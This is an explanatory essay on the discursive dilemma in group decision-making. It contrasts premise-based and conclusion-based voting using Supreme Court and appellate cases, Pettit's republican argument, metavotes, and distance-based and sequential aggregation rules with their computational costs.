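Judges do not rule on their own affairs, so the legal case for conclusion voting needs a different argument. Legal scholars call the conclusion-based procedure outcome voting and the premise-based procedure issue voting. According to Nash's *A context-sensitive voting protocol paradigm for multimember courts*, American judges have traditionally voted on outcomes but sometimes switch to issues, generally without acknowledging that there is a choice.

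One such switch provoked the law professor John Rogers to defend the tradition. In *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas Co.* (1989), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether the state of Pennsylvania could be liable in federal court for the cost of cleaning up pollution. It could be liable only if a federal statute allowed such suits and the Constitution allowed Congress to authorise them. The justices divided as follows:

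| Justices | Statute allows the suit? | Constitution allows it? | Winner on their own reasoning | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | yes | company | company |
| White | no | yes | state | company |
| Scalia | yes | no | state | state |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor, Kennedy | no | no | state | state |
| Majority | yes (5–4) | yes (5–4) | state (5–4) | company (5–4) |

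Only four justices accepted both points, so the state should have won. But Justice White, after arguing for six pages that the statute did not allow the suit, accepted the majority's view of the statute and voted against the state. Justice Scalia agreed with the majority on the statute but did not defer to it on the Constitution, and neither justice explained his choice.

Rogers (1991), in *I Vote This Way Because I'm Wrong*, examined about 150 Supreme Court cases in which a justice could have deferred like this. He also found five cases in which justices voted against their own position because the Court had split three ways and could not otherwise issue a judgment. Rogers (1996), in *"Issue Voting" by Multimember Appellate Courts*, reports that apart from those deadlocks, only two justices had done what White did, both in the same 1971 case.

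Besides appealing to tradition, Rogers argues that the reasons courts follow precedent do not carry over to a judge deferring to colleagues. Courts follow precedent so that people can rely on the law and so that like cases come out alike, but nobody can have relied on a majority view in a case that the court is still deciding. He also doubts that judges could say when to defer. If the purpose is to make the court's reasoning coherent, they would have to defer every time, and then there might be no dissents.

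Rogers thinks that a rule of always deferring to the majority on each issue would lead to intolerable results. Suppose that four of nine justices believe the Fifth Amendment forbids an execution but the Eighth does not, and another four believe the reverse. Each argument loses by five votes to four, so the state executes the prisoner, although eight of the nine justices think the Constitution forbids it.

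The example is powerful, but partly, perhaps, because of the stakes. It has the same structure as List's prison case, since in both a majority rejects each ground for a conclusion that most or all of the judges accept. Many people will want a vote on the conclusion in the execution case and a vote on the grounds in the prison case, and each time that method spares the defendant. Rogers himself objects to choosing a method for this reason. When Justice Kennedy deferred to his colleagues in a 1991 capital case and helped overturn the conviction, Rogers warned that a rule of deference only in the prisoner's favour would hide a substantive legal preference inside the voting method.

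His better argument is that, under outcome voting, the judges can tell the losing side that a majority of them think the law requires the result. Pennsylvania lost *Union Gas* even though five of the nine justices had reasoned that it should win. Post and Salop (1996), who favour issue voting, were unpersuaded by his argument in *Issues and Outcomes, Guidance, and Indeterminacy*. But the Supreme Court came to regard *Union Gas* as a weak precedent, largely because a majority had disagreed with the lead opinion's reasoning, and overruled it in 1996.

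Maxwell Stearns, another law professor, defends outcome voting using Arrow's theorem. He argues that it lets a court reach a decision even when no stable majority agrees on both the grounds and the result, and he presents the practice as a natural development in how courts decide. George and Pushaw (2002), in *How is Constitutional Law Made?*, a review of his book, object that he justifies keeping outcome voting but gives no history of how it emerged, and they suggest it may simply be the obvious default. His justification is also limited because the Court's three-way deadlocks arose under outcome voting, and issue voting would produce a ruling in the contract case just as surely.

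### What the group leaves undecided

A group that votes only on the conclusion has no stated reasons for its decision, which can cause trouble when the next decision comes up. If a supplier offers the workers a cheaper guard a month later, the company has no view on whether the danger is serious. If a developer asks to build a lodge for eco-tourists in the new national park, legislators who protected the habitat for economic reasons may welcome it, while those who consider the place sacred may find it offensive. The park's managers then have to deal with the disagreement the legislature avoided, and they have no guidance on it.

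Courts have a similar problem because their decisions guide later cases. In *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon* (1969), a labour agency had relied on its own earlier rule to order an employer to give unions a list of employees' names and addresses. The order would be overturned only if the agency had made the rule improperly and the order could not stand without it. Six of the nine justices thought the agency had made the rule improperly and five thought the order could not stand without it, but only two thought both, so the Court upheld the order.

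Rogers considers two possible later cases. In one, everyone agrees that the rule was improper, and the Court would strike down the order by five votes to four. In the other, everyone agrees that the order depended on the rule, and the Court would strike it down by six votes to three. No justice would think that the Court had decided all three cases correctly.

Rogers accepts this incoherence as a drawback of having several judges. He points out that the Court would still decide each kind of case the same way every time, and that lower courts can work out the law by combining the justices' opinions. In 1972 five justices refused, on three different grounds, to apply a doctrine that stops American courts from judging what a foreign government does on its own territory. A federal appeals court later combined their opinions and held that the doctrine does not apply when all three grounds are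 present. Judges can also treat the narrowest ground as the Court's holding. Stearns defends this rule because it limits the ruling to a position that was at least the second choice of a majority. Both methods recover some reasons from judges' individual opinions, so they don't help a committee that records only its members' verdicts.

These gaps make a group's judgments incomplete only if the premises are on its agenda. A minimal liberal can answer that the premises should never have been there. This is convincing when they are about the source of human rights, but much less so when they are about the danger of electrocution, because the workers still have to decide whether to keep using the equipment.

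## The case for letting votes on the premises decide

Many groups make decisions about people who have no vote and may want to object. List gives the example of a university committee that grants tenure only to candidates who excel in both teaching and research. One member thinks the candidate excels only in teaching, another only in research, and the third in both. If the committee votes on tenure itself, it turns her down two to one.

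Suppose she asks what was wrong with her application. If she argues that her research is excellent, two of the three members already agree, and the same is true of her teaching. She has been denied tenure, but there is no majority objection for her to rebut. Defenders of the premise-based procedure think a group should not be able to treat people this way, and Pettit has developed their argument most fully.

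### Contesting a decision

Pettit starts from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that defines freedom as not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power. A state has to interfere in people's lives by taxing and punishing them, so the problem is how to keep that interference from being arbitrary.

Elections help, but a majority can still tyrannise a minority, and the officials, judges and police who apply the law can impose their own will as they interpret it. Pettit concludes that people must also be able to contest particular decisions. To do so, they need to know the reasons for a decision, to be free to argue that those reasons are false or do not support it, and to expect a fair hearing. He extends the argument to workplaces, community organisations and even families.

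A right to hear a group's reasons is of little use unless the group is bound by them. Pettit calls an agent "conversable" if critics can take its words at face value and use them to criticize what it later does. A committee that votes on teaching and research and then applies its own rule is conversable. It would have to give this candidate tenure, and if it turned down someone else for weak research, that person could challenge the finding directly. A committee that votes only on tenure may make a decision that contradicts its members' majority views on teaching and research, so there is little point in asking it for those views. Pettit calls such a group "inherently unconversable".

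He compares it to a person with several selves who is thinking of buying a Volvo. His economic self wants a car but finds a Volvo too expensive. His ecological self wants no car but thinks a Volvo is the best kind. His social self, which likes to keep up with the neighbours, wants a car and thinks it should be a Volvo. If he lets his selves vote on whether to buy a Volvo, he won't buy one. Yet if he answers questions about his reasons in the same way, he will say that he ought to have a car and that a Volvo is the best car for him, so nobody could reason with him.

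A natural response is that members can answer for themselves, as judges do when they write separate opinions. The candidate could go to the member who doubts her research, and if she persuaded him, she would win. Pettit replies that members leave while the group carries on, and that many groups have too many members for anyone to approach individually. He also argues that conclusion voting makes the outcome depend on how far the majorities for the premises overlap, which has nothing to do with whether the reasons are good.

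The practical replies are strong for a government department but weak for a committee of three. The argument about overlap is less convincing whatever the group, because the overlap is the number of members who think the candidate meets both standards, and a defender of conclusion voting will say that this is what the committee should count.

Pettit expects premise voting to improve members' judgment too. When members vote only on the conclusion, they can hide a prejudice more easily, and one who has decided that the research is weak has no need to read the teaching file. If the committee votes on research and teaching separately, every member has to give a view on both.

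### Two demands, and more than one way to meet them

List separates two demands in this position. Conversability requires a group to support its decisions with reasons that it has collectively decided on and made public. Integrity, which he adapts from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, requires the group's reasons and decisions to form a coherent whole, across issues and over time. A committee that votes only on tenure fails the conversability demand. If it votes separately on teaching, research and tenure, it has reasons on record but fails the integrity demand when those reasons contradict its decision.

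Pettit uses the term "collectivising reason" for a group requiring its collective views to be consistent, instead of leaving each member to be consistent alone. The premise-based procedure does this, but a group can also do it by revising a premise to fit the conclusion. For example, the tenure committee could let its refusal stand and declare that the candidate's research is not excellent, overruling the two members who think it is.

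Dietrich (2012), in *Judgment Aggregation and the Discursive Dilemma*, classes this as conclusion-based aggregation. He also observes that people often infer from the state's need to give reasons that premise-based aggregation is better. That inference is too quick, since the committee that faults the candidate's research has given a public reason that fits its decision. But the committee could just as well have faulted her teaching, and could switch to that reason if she proved that her research was excellent. A reason chosen to fit the verdict therefore gives her little basis for challenging it.

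### Consistency over time

Some groups never discuss their reasons at all, and are content with what Sunstein calls incompletely theorized agreements. Pettit thinks that they will run into the dilemma anyway, because their past decisions pile up and begin to limit what they can consistently decide next. His main example is the party that decides on taxes, defence and other spending at separate meetings. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, divides its members as follows:

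| | Raise taxes? (March) | Raise defence spending? (June) | Raise other spending? (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | no | yes | no (cut it) |
| Member B | no | no (cut it) | yes |
| Member C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | no (2–1) | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) |

If the party will not borrow, each member has a workable budget and the majority does not.

Pettit argues that people who pursue a purpose together have to make judgments about how to achieve it. Sooner or later, their earlier judgments will imply an answer to a new question that most members reject. If the group accepts both the implied answer and the majority's, its actions cannot all serve its purpose, and outsiders will stop taking it seriously. So it has to reason consistently as a group, which Pettit calls collectivising reason. It could do this by reversing an earlier judgment, such as a promise about taxes, and sometimes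 it should. But if it did so every time, nobody could rely on anything it said. Earlier judgments must therefore usually act as premises for later ones.

The party's need to be reliable supports premise voting more directly than the argument from contestability does, because it explains why votes on the premises should normally decide. But on this argument, the premises are just whatever the party decided first. If it had decided in March to raise other spending and in June not to raise taxes, it would have to refuse the defence increase in September. The need to be reliable gives the party a good reason to keep its first two promises, but it is not evidence that they were the right ones to make.

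Pettit's argument is about groups that can reason collectively, such as committees with assigned criteria, churches and political movements that want a shared account of what they stand for, and organisations with a record to defend. He accepts that an electorate is too large to do this. Opinion polls may show that the public wants lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else, but nobody can reasonably accuse it of breaking its word.

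### Groups as agents

Pettit goes further and claims that a group that collectivises reason is an agent in its own right. List and Pettit later wrote a book on this, *Group Agency* (2011). The philosopher Anthony Quinton held the opposing view, that saying a group believes something is only a short way of saying that all or most of its members do. The workers who vote on the electrical guard are a counterexample. Once they have voted on the premises, their chairperson can announce that the company intends to give up the pay rise, even though none of them intends it at that moment.

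According to Pettit, an agent's beliefs and intentions have to fit together over time, and the agent has to act on them. A group that adopts each new majority view fails this test, even if its members understand the arrangement well, while a group that collectivises reason passes. The latter group also states its views in words and lets critics hold it to them, which for Pettit makes it a person. He does not think the group has a mind separate from its members, since two groups whose members had the same judgments and accepted the same procedure would have the same collective views. Such persons cannot see, remember or feel anything for themselves, and he describes them as "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic".

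The claim about agency adds less to the case for premise voting than it seems to. Kornhauser and Sager point out that wanting to treat groups like individuals does not settle whether reasons or outcomes should come first. If the workers' company kept the pay rise and officially declared the guard ineffective, its views would be just as consistent. And someone who doubts that companies have beliefs can still insist that a tenure committee follow its published reasons.

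### Issue voting in the courts

The legal scholars Post and Salop favor issue voting. They contend that outcome voting gives lower courts little guidance, makes the law incoherent and dependent on the order in which cases arrive, and wastes the benefits of having several judges decide together. In *Wild voting paradox case in the 3rd Circuit*, a 2015 post on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, Post describes the most forthright exchange he knew of between judges about which method to use, which took place in a federal appeals court.

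Hanover Realty had agreed to build a Wegmans supermarket on its land. Village Supermarkets, which owned the local ShopRite, filed numerous challenges to the building permits. Hanover sued under antitrust law, claiming that the challenges were baseless and meant only to keep a competitor out. To continue, it had to show that it was entitled to bring an antitrust claim, and to defeat the broad immunity that the law gives people who petition the government. The judges divided as follows:

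| | Hanover may sue? | Village immune? | Winner on the judge's own reasoning | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuentes | yes | no | Hanover | Hanover |
| Ambro | no | no | Village | Hanover |
| Greenberg | yes | yes | Village | Village |
| Majority | yes (2–1) | no (2–1) | Village (2–1) | Hanover (2–1) |

In *Hanover 3201 Realty, LLC v. Village Supermarkets, Inc*, Judge Ambro thought that a landlord outside the supermarket business had no antitrust claim. But he accepted his colleagues' view as the law of the circuit and went on to side with Hanover on immunity. Unlike Justice White in *Union Gas*, he explained why he accepted a view he disagreed with. The judges had to act as a court, he wrote, and courts publish reasons so that their judgments will not be or seem arbitrary. That works only if the reasons support the result; otherwise, courts might as well issue orders without opinions.

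The consequences for later cases support him. If Village had won, the next landlord in Hanover's position would have faced a precedent in which the landlord lost even though one majority held that such landlords could sue and another rejected the immunity defence.

Judge Greenberg dissented. He observed that two out of three is a majority, and he thought a panel should reach the result that follows from its members' independent views, as federal appeals courts have long done.

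Rogers had doubted that judges could say when to defer to their colleagues, and Ambro proposed a test. Under it, judges should vote issue by issue if the issues would have reached them in separate appeals, had the parties been able to appeal each ruling as it was made. If Hanover could have appealed that way, it would have won two to one on its right to sue and then, with that point settled, two to one on immunity. The test does not depend on which side benefits, which answers Rogers's worry that judges will choose a method to get the result they like. But it treats a ruling in the present case as a precedent, and Rogers does not accept that the reasons for following precedent apply to such a ruling.

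Issue voting looks worst in criminal appeals like the one Kornhauser and Sager describe, where most of the judges think the trial was defective but no single ground has a majority. In Pettit's version, the grounds are inadmissible evidence and a forced confession. He agrees that it would be implausible to refuse a retrial, and suggests how a court could grant one and still collectivise reason.

The court could revise its finding on one of the grounds, but the votes don't show which one. It could treat "inadmissible evidence or a forced confession" as a single proposition, which is the same as voting on the conclusion. Or it could dismiss a ground only if all the judges reject it. One judge could then order a retrial against two colleagues who see nothing wrong with the trial. That rule may suit a court whose main concern is to avoid denying a deserving appellant a retrial, but the court would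 have to apply it in every appeal, not just the paradoxical ones.

### Do legislatures owe the same consistency?

Kornhauser and Sager doubt that an argument of this kind carries over to legislatures. They think a court could easily follow a rule of always voting on the reasons, because legal doctrine determines which issues decide a case, although they consider such a rule misguided even for courts. A legislature has no fixed list of premises. Under Robert's Rules of Order, a standard manual for American meetings, a proposal reaches its final vote through motions and amendments, and whether members ever vote on the reasons for it is largely an accident.

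Legislators may also be surer of a conclusion than of any reason for it. Kornhauser and Sager imagine a legislature split into three equal groups over a bill to ease restrictions on abortion. The first group opposes the bill because it thinks abortion takes a person's life. The second supports the bill on grounds of equality between the sexes, and the third on grounds of personal autonomy. Neither supporting group accepts the other's principle, so a vote on the principles would defeat the bill. Yet both groups may be more certain that the present law is unjust than of why it is. Individuals often reason like this, adjusting their principles to fit firm judgments about particular cases. Kornhauser and Sager conclude that the shared judgment that the law is unjust is itself the legislature's reason for changing it.

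Kornhauser and Sager also raise a problem about consistency over time. Suppose one statute makes sense only if A is true and B is false, a second only if both are false, and a third only if both are true. A legislature that has passed all three cannot defend any of them to an objector by citing the reasons for it, because it rejected those reasons when it passed the others. Reason voting therefore requires consistency across a whole legislative programme, and perhaps across the programmes of later legislatures. They ask whether passing the second statute would implicitly repeal the first.

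Legislators also represent other people. Suppose two thirds of citizens favour the abortion bill on grounds of equality, while their representatives split three ways as before. If the legislature votes on reasons, it defeats a law that most citizens want for a reason they share.

List and Pettit replied in 2005, and their other work shows how much of this they can accept. Pettit can accept that reasons must stay consistent over time, since his party example is about that. List objects that Kornhauser and Sager wrongly present Pettit as concerned mainly with single decisions. Pettit also allows groups to change their minds, so a legislature could pass the second statute if it openly disowned its reasons for the first. And a group that is surer of its conclusion than of its premises may keep the conclusion and revise a premise.

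These concessions protect the demand for consistency better than they protect premise voting. To pass the abortion bill, the legislature would have to endorse a principle that two thirds of its members reject, or adopt "equality or autonomy" as a single premise, which would give it hardly more guidance than the bill itself. The concessions also do not help with representation. Pettit's argument suggests that the reasons that count are those of the body whose decision people want to contest, but the citizens in the example would still lose a law they had agreed reasons for.

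Kornhauser and Sager seem right that a general rule of voting on reasons would serve legislatures badly. But many public bodies are more like courts. When a committee awards contracts on published criteria, those criteria are its premises, and a losing bidder can fairly ask which one the bid failed.

### Reasons that no member holds

Premise voting can also produce a set of reasons that no voter accepts in full. Like overruling a unanimous group, this takes at least three premises. It happens to the three workers, each of whom rejects one of the company's official reasons for buying the guard.

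Pettit treats such gaps as something a group must accept to be consistent, and as a sign that its views are its own. That is unlikely to satisfy a worker who is losing a pay rise. Pettit's argument from contestability is a better answer. People usually challenge reasons one at a time, and two workers can defend each of the company's reasons. Worker 1, who thinks the guard is useless, knows what he has to disprove and needs to persuade only one of the others. If he succeeds, the company must drop the plan.

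This answer works as long as the premises are separate questions. Suppose that worker 1 is thinking of a cheap guard that he could afford but that would not work, while worker 3 is thinking of an expensive one that would work but that she could not afford. Worker 2 believes that some guard is both effective and affordable. The votes then come out as before, and the company commits itself to buying an effective, affordable guard that only worker 2 thinks exists, though worker 2 doesn't think the danger is serious. The workers need to agree on which guard they mean before they vote on whether it would work and whether they could afford it.

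## The case for choosing the method case by case, or for a different rule

Conclusion-based voting suits friends choosing a restaurant, while a committee with published criteria is better served by the premise-based method. Kornhauser and Sager think that court cases also differ too much for one method to suit them all. When the two methods give opposite results, they want the judges to discuss which method fits the case and then vote on that question, which they call a metavote.

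The judges should consider whether the outcome or the reasons for it matter more, whether the issues are independent, and how serious the consequences would be. They should also consider the lower courts' need for guidance and the running of their own court. These considerations can conflict. If hundreds of people have signed the same contract, lower courts need to know whether it is valid, which favours voting on the issues. But if paying damages would ruin the defendant, it may matter more that two of the three judges think he owes nothing.

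Even a purely factual question may call for different methods at different times. In their 2004 article, Kornhauser and Sager imagine three policymakers deciding whether to cut car emissions drastically. All agree that the cut makes sense only if severe warming is coming and new technology will not prevent it.

| | Severe warming coming? | Technology will prevent it? | Cut emissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
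| Policymaker X | yes | no | yes |
| Policymaker Y | yes | yes | no |
| Policymaker Z | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes (2–1) | no (2–1) | no (2–1) |

Which method is better here depends on how sure the three policymakers are of their answers. Suppose X is only 60 per cent sure of each of hers, and the two questions are unrelated. She should then put the chance that the cut is necessary at 36 per cent and oppose it, although her answers about warming and technology stay the same. The votes on the premises would support a cut that all three policymakers oppose. If X is nearly certain and the other two have only slight doubts, premise voting looks much better. A yes-or-no ballot doesn't record how sure each person is, so the group has to discuss this before it can choose its method sensibly.

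### Arizona v. Fulminante

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the choice of method decided whether a man on death row would get a new trial. Rogers objected to Justice Kennedy's vote in this case. Oreste Fulminante had told a fellow prisoner that he murdered his 11-year-old stepdaughter. The prisoner, a paid FBI informant, had offered to protect him from other inmates if he told the truth. A trial court admitted the confession as evidence, but the Arizona Supreme Court ordered a new trial without it.

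The justices faced three questions. Had the informant coerced the confession? If so, could the "harmless error" rule, which lets a conviction stand when a mistake at trial clearly made no difference, apply to a coerced confession? And if it could, was the mistake harmless here?

| Justices | Coerced? | Can the rule apply? | Harmless here? | Result on their own reasoning | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
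| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | new trial | new trial |
| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | conviction stands | conviction stands |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | conviction stands | new trial |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | conviction stands | conviction stands |
| Souter | no | yes | no answer | conviction stands | conviction stands |
| Majority | yes (5–4) | yes (5–4) | no (5–3) | conviction stands (5–4) | new trial (5–4) |

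Kennedy thought that Fulminante had confessed voluntarily, which would have settled the case for him. But he accepted five colleagues' finding that the confession was coerced, and concluded that admitting it had not been harmless. He said he wanted to give the Arizona court "a clear mandate" in a capital case. Kornhauser and Sager list both guidance for lower courts and the gravity of the consequences among the considerations for choosing a method.

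The four justices in White's group also worked from a premise they had rejected. After they lost on whether the harmless-error rule could apply, they applied it, though this did not change their votes. Souter did not address whether the error was harmless, which was irrelevant on his view of the confession. Issue voting works smoothly only if judges also answer the questions that their own views make irrelevant.

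The Court held no metavote, so Kennedy in effect chose the method for everyone. Davidson's *The Mechanics of Judicial Vote Switching* describes something similar in cases where the Court splits three ways over what to do. The justices might disagree about which rule should break the deadlock, but one of them can prevent that debate by switching sides. Nash complains that judges in the same case sometimes follow different methods.

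### Choosing the method for its result

Judges who are free to choose a method may choose the one that gives the verdict they want. If all of them did this in a metavote on the method, outcome voting would win in every paradoxical case, because the two methods give opposite verdicts and outcome voting gives the one that most judges favor. Every case would then come out as it does under outcome voting. In *Fulminante*, five justices, including Kennedy, thought the conviction should stand, so the Court would have chosen outcome voting by five votes to four.

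A metavote can change the verdict only if at least one judge votes for a method under which her own side loses. Some judges are willing to do this, since Justice Kennedy and Judge Ambro both acted against their own verdicts in this way. If no judge on a particular court is willing, the metavote does no more harm than the traditional practice it replaces.

Choosing the method case by case could do harm on a court where only some judges are scrupulous. Four judges who are about to lose on outcomes need one conscientious colleague from the other side to join them in choosing issue voting. If the four never do the same when the positions are reversed, their side will win more cases over time.

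Justice Thomas's record shows how hard it is to tell whether a judge is choosing a method for its result. Cohen's *A Tale of Two Vote Switches* compares two of his votes, one of them in *Borden v. United States* (2021). The case concerned whether a law that lengthens sentences for people with violent records covers reckless crimes. Four justices thought one clause covered them. Thomas thought a different clause did, but the Court had struck that clause down in 2015. The other four thought the law did not cover reckless crimes. A majority therefore rejected each ground, even though five justices believed that the law, properly read, covered such crimes. Thomas accepted the 2015 ruling, which he considered wrong, and gave the defendant a fifth vote. He said that voting the other way would confuse the lower courts.

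In *McDonald v. City of Chicago* (2010), the votes had split in the same pattern over whether the right to own a handgun binds states and cities. Four justices relied on one clause of the Constitution and Thomas on another, and a majority rejected each clause as grounds. That time Thomas kept to his own reasoning, and the Court applied the right to states and cities by five votes to four. Cohen says this creates the impression that Thomas uses issue voting when it suits him. But it is unclear what Thomas stood to gain in *Borden*, where he wrote that he hesitated to help the defendant. The two votes show that he was inconsistent, which is easier to prove than bias. If the Court had held a metavote in each case, Thomas would have found it harder to avoid explaining the difference.

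*McDonald* also weakens the argument from guidance. Cohen notes that lower courts have mostly had no trouble following the decision, because they usually need to know only that the right applies. But they have divided over whether the right covers noncitizens, which may depend on the clause it comes from.

Rogers makes the more basic complaint that Kennedy's vote, like White's in *Union Gas*, threatens the Supreme Court's claim to consist of reasoned decision-makers. He was astonished that anyone would want courts to vote regularly on their method. This seems too harsh on the metavote, since judges who choose a method openly and give their reasons are less arbitrary than White, who gave none. Still, it is fair to worry that the parties cannot know before the case which method will decide it.

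Nash agrees that no single method suits every case, but he finds three faults in Kornhauser and Sager's version. It gives special treatment to cases about certain subjects, it does not address what happens when judges disagree about the method, and its criteria make such disagreements more likely. The metavote, in which the judges vote on which method to use, can also reproduce the original paradox. Suppose the judges agree that issue voting is right only if the issues are independent and the lower courts need guidance. One judge accepts only the first condition, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts both. If the judges vote on each condition, they choose issue voting, but if they vote directly on the method, they reject it.

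Nash's own proposal treats cases alike regardless of subject, relies more on bright lines, and includes a procedure for settling disputes about the method. He also proposes procedural reforms to limit the damage a paradox does, which he thinks courts could adopt even if they rejected the rest. Ambro's test, which depends on whether the issues could have reached the court in separate appeals, also draws a fairly bright line. Fixed criteria respond less well to the circumstances of a case, but that seems acceptable in a court that decides other people's rights, because they leave judges less room to choose the method that gives the verdict they want.

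### Counting every vote at once

After a metavote, the court still uses one set of votes and ignores the other, whereas a distance-based rule uses all of them. The rule compares every consistent judgment set the group could adopt with the members' judgments and selects the one with the fewest total disagreements. The number of propositions on which two judgment sets differ is their Hamming distance, which *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello 2014) defines so that a proposition and its negation count once.

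In the contract case there are four consistent rulings, and the judges disagree with them as follows:

| Possible ruling | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Contract, no breach, not liable | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| No contract, breach, not liable | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No contract, no breach, not liable | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The result is a tie among the three judges' own opinions. The rule excludes only the opinion that no judge gave, so the court would still need some other way to decide whether the defendant has to pay.

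Ties are less of a problem when the majorities differ in size. Each consistent ruling overrules at least one majority, which adds that majority's margin to the number of disagreements. All the majorities in the contract case are two to one, so overruling any of them adds one disagreement.

*Donaldson v. Becket* (1774), a British copyright case, was different. The House of Lords asked eleven judges whether authors had a copyright at common law, whether it survived publication, and whether a statute had since ended it. Two of the four surviving reports, which Davidson uses, give these votes:

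| Judges | Common-law right? | Survives publication? | Survives the statute? | Copyright? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackstone and four others | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gould, DeGrey | yes | yes | no | no |
| Aston, Smith | yes | no | yes | no |
| Prestoff | no | yes | no | no |
| Eyre | no | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes (9–2) | yes (8–3) | yes (7–4) | no (6–5) |

If the judges recognise the copyright, they overrule only the six-to-five majority against it, and the total is 15 disagreements. Their next best option is to hold that the statute ended the right, which overrules a seven-to-four majority and brings the total to 17. The distance-based rule therefore favours the copyright, as the premise-based procedure does, although the Lords decided against it.

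The rule does not always give the premise-based result. If the three workers use it to decide about the electrical guard, buying the guard overrules a unanimous vote, while rejecting one premise overrules only a two-to-one vote. The rule ties on which premise to reject, but the workers keep their pay rise in every tied result.

Computer scientists had already developed similar techniques for belief merging, which combines several databases into one consistent set of beliefs. In *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, Slavkovik (2016) gives the example of a program that should recommend *The Lord of the Rings* to people who are over thirteen, have watched at least two other fantasy films and have not said they dislike the books. The program may have to collect these facts from sources that contradict one another.

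Endriss and colleagues point to Gabriella Pigozzi, who in 2006 applied belief merging, a method for combining databases, to the discursive dilemma. Her approach treats the judges as the databases and the contract rule as a constraint that any result must satisfy. The group first removes the results that break the constraint, then looks for the one closest to its members' views. In the contract case, this prevents a contradictory ruling but still leaves a tie.

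A distance-based rule gives up systematicity, and it can also overrule a unanimous group, though less readily than premise voting does. Suppose a grant bid must meet at least four of twelve criteria. Each of three reviewers thinks it meets exactly four, but no two of them name the same criterion. All three want to fund the bid, yet every criterion fails by two votes to one. Compared with following the majority on every question, rejecting the bid adds three disagreements with the reviewers' individual judgments, because it overrules one unanimous vote. Funding it adds four, one for each two-to-one vote overruled. The rule chooses the outcome with fewer disagreements, so it rejects the bid.

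The rule's result also depends on how the group writes its agenda. In the simplified contract case, "the plaintiff is entitled to damages" is true exactly when "the defendant is liable" is true. If the court adds it as a fourth proposition, finding for the plaintiff produces six disagreements, while accepting only the contract or only the breach produces five. The defendant now wins, although no judge has changed their mind. A group that uses this rule therefore needs to settle its agenda before anyone knows how members will vote.

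Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010), in *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues*, propose a method that works with degrees of belief. A proposition's starting score is the share of members who accept it, and its negation is scored separately. The method then requires a conclusion to have at least as much support as the weakest premise in any argument for it. In the contract case, two thirds of the judges reject liability, but two thirds accept each premise, so the argument for liability also has a strength of two thirds. Similarly, two thirds accept the breach and two thirds reject liability, which together make an equally strong argument that there was no contract. Every proposition ties with its negation, so the court reaches no decision on any of them.

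For the workers, the method rejects the sacrifice, because the unanimous vote against it outweighs the argument for it, whose premises each have only two-thirds support. It leaves all three premises open, which avoids rejecting one of them arbitrarily. The method treats members alike, adopts the majority judgments whenever they are consistent, and always preserves unanimous judgments. But it violates independence, and sometimes completeness too.

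### Deciding in sequence

Under sequential voting, earlier decisions bind later ones, so the result can depend on the order in which the group considers the propositions, as it does in the contract case. Theorists call this path dependence. A court that follows its own precedents has the same problem across cases.

Davidson illustrates this with the copyright judges. If three earlier disputes had each raised just one of the questions, the judges would have held that the common-law right existed, that it survived publication and that the statute had not ended it. Those precedents would then have required them to uphold the copyright in *Donaldson*. Because *Donaldson* came first, a vote on outcomes went the other way, so the right to print a book would have depended on the order in which people sued.

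In a legislature, someone may choose the order of voting to influence the result. Kornhauser and Sager note that the rules on motions and amendments largely determine whether members vote on a proposal as a whole or on its parts, and that people can manipulate these rules. A group can reduce this danger by fixing the order in advance or by basing it on the votes. The ranked agenda rule, covered in Slavkovik's course, bases the order on the votes. It starts with the proposition that has the most support and works down, skipping any that contradicts what the group has already accepted.

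For the copyright judges, this means accepting the three premises first, by nine, eight and seven votes, and then leaving out the judgment against the copyright, which has six votes but is inconsistent with them. The rule always respects unanimity, because it takes the unanimous judgments first and these cannot conflict. But in the contract case all the majorities are the same size, so the rule does not settle the order and the three-way tie returns. Like the other sequential rules, it gives up independence.

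### The cost of computing the result

The number of possible results doubles with each independent premise. Two premises allow four results, few enough to check by hand, but thirty allow more than a billion. A group using the premise-based procedure doesn't need to search through the possible results, because it only counts the votes on each premise and works out what follows. Endriss and colleagues show that a computer can do this in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate as the agenda and the group get larger. The same is true of rules that accept a proposition once it reaches a fixed number of votes.

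They prove that the distance-based rule is much harder to compute. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found, and nobody knows a fast method that solves all of them. The distance-based rule is "complete for parallel access to NP", meaning roughly that it is as hard as any problem a computer could solve quickly if it could submit one batch of NP questions and get the answers immediately. Some well-known voting rules are equally hard, including Kemeny's, which looks for the ranking of candidates closest to the voters' own rankings.

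Finding out in advance whether a paradox is possible can be even harder. Endriss and colleagues call an agenda safe for a procedure if no combination of consistent individual judgments can lead the group to a contradiction. For several broad classes of procedure, checking safety has a level of difficulty above NP.

These results describe the worst cases, with long agendas and complicated logical connections. A court with three issues can list every possible ruling on one page. Slavkovik considers the amount of computation a serious drawback of judgment aggregation but not a reason to abandon it, since researchers have found ways to speed up other computationally demanding problems in logic.

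## What counts as a premise, and who decides

A group can vote on its premises only if its members agree on what the premises are. Sometimes an outside body has settled this. For example, a tenure committee applies criteria set by the university, and trustees follow the instructions in a trust deed. Other groups have to work out their own principles, as a political party does when it writes a programme. Their members may disagree about which of their beliefs are premises and which are conclusions.

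List and Pettit regard premise voting as a promising way for a group to stay consistent, but they admit that nothing about a proposition marks it as a premise. People make different assumptions about which kinds of proposition matter most, so "one individual's modus ponens may be another's modus tollens". One member may settle the simple questions first and accept whatever conclusion follows from them (modus ponens). Another may be surer that the conclusion is false than that every premise is true, and so reject a premise (modus tollens).

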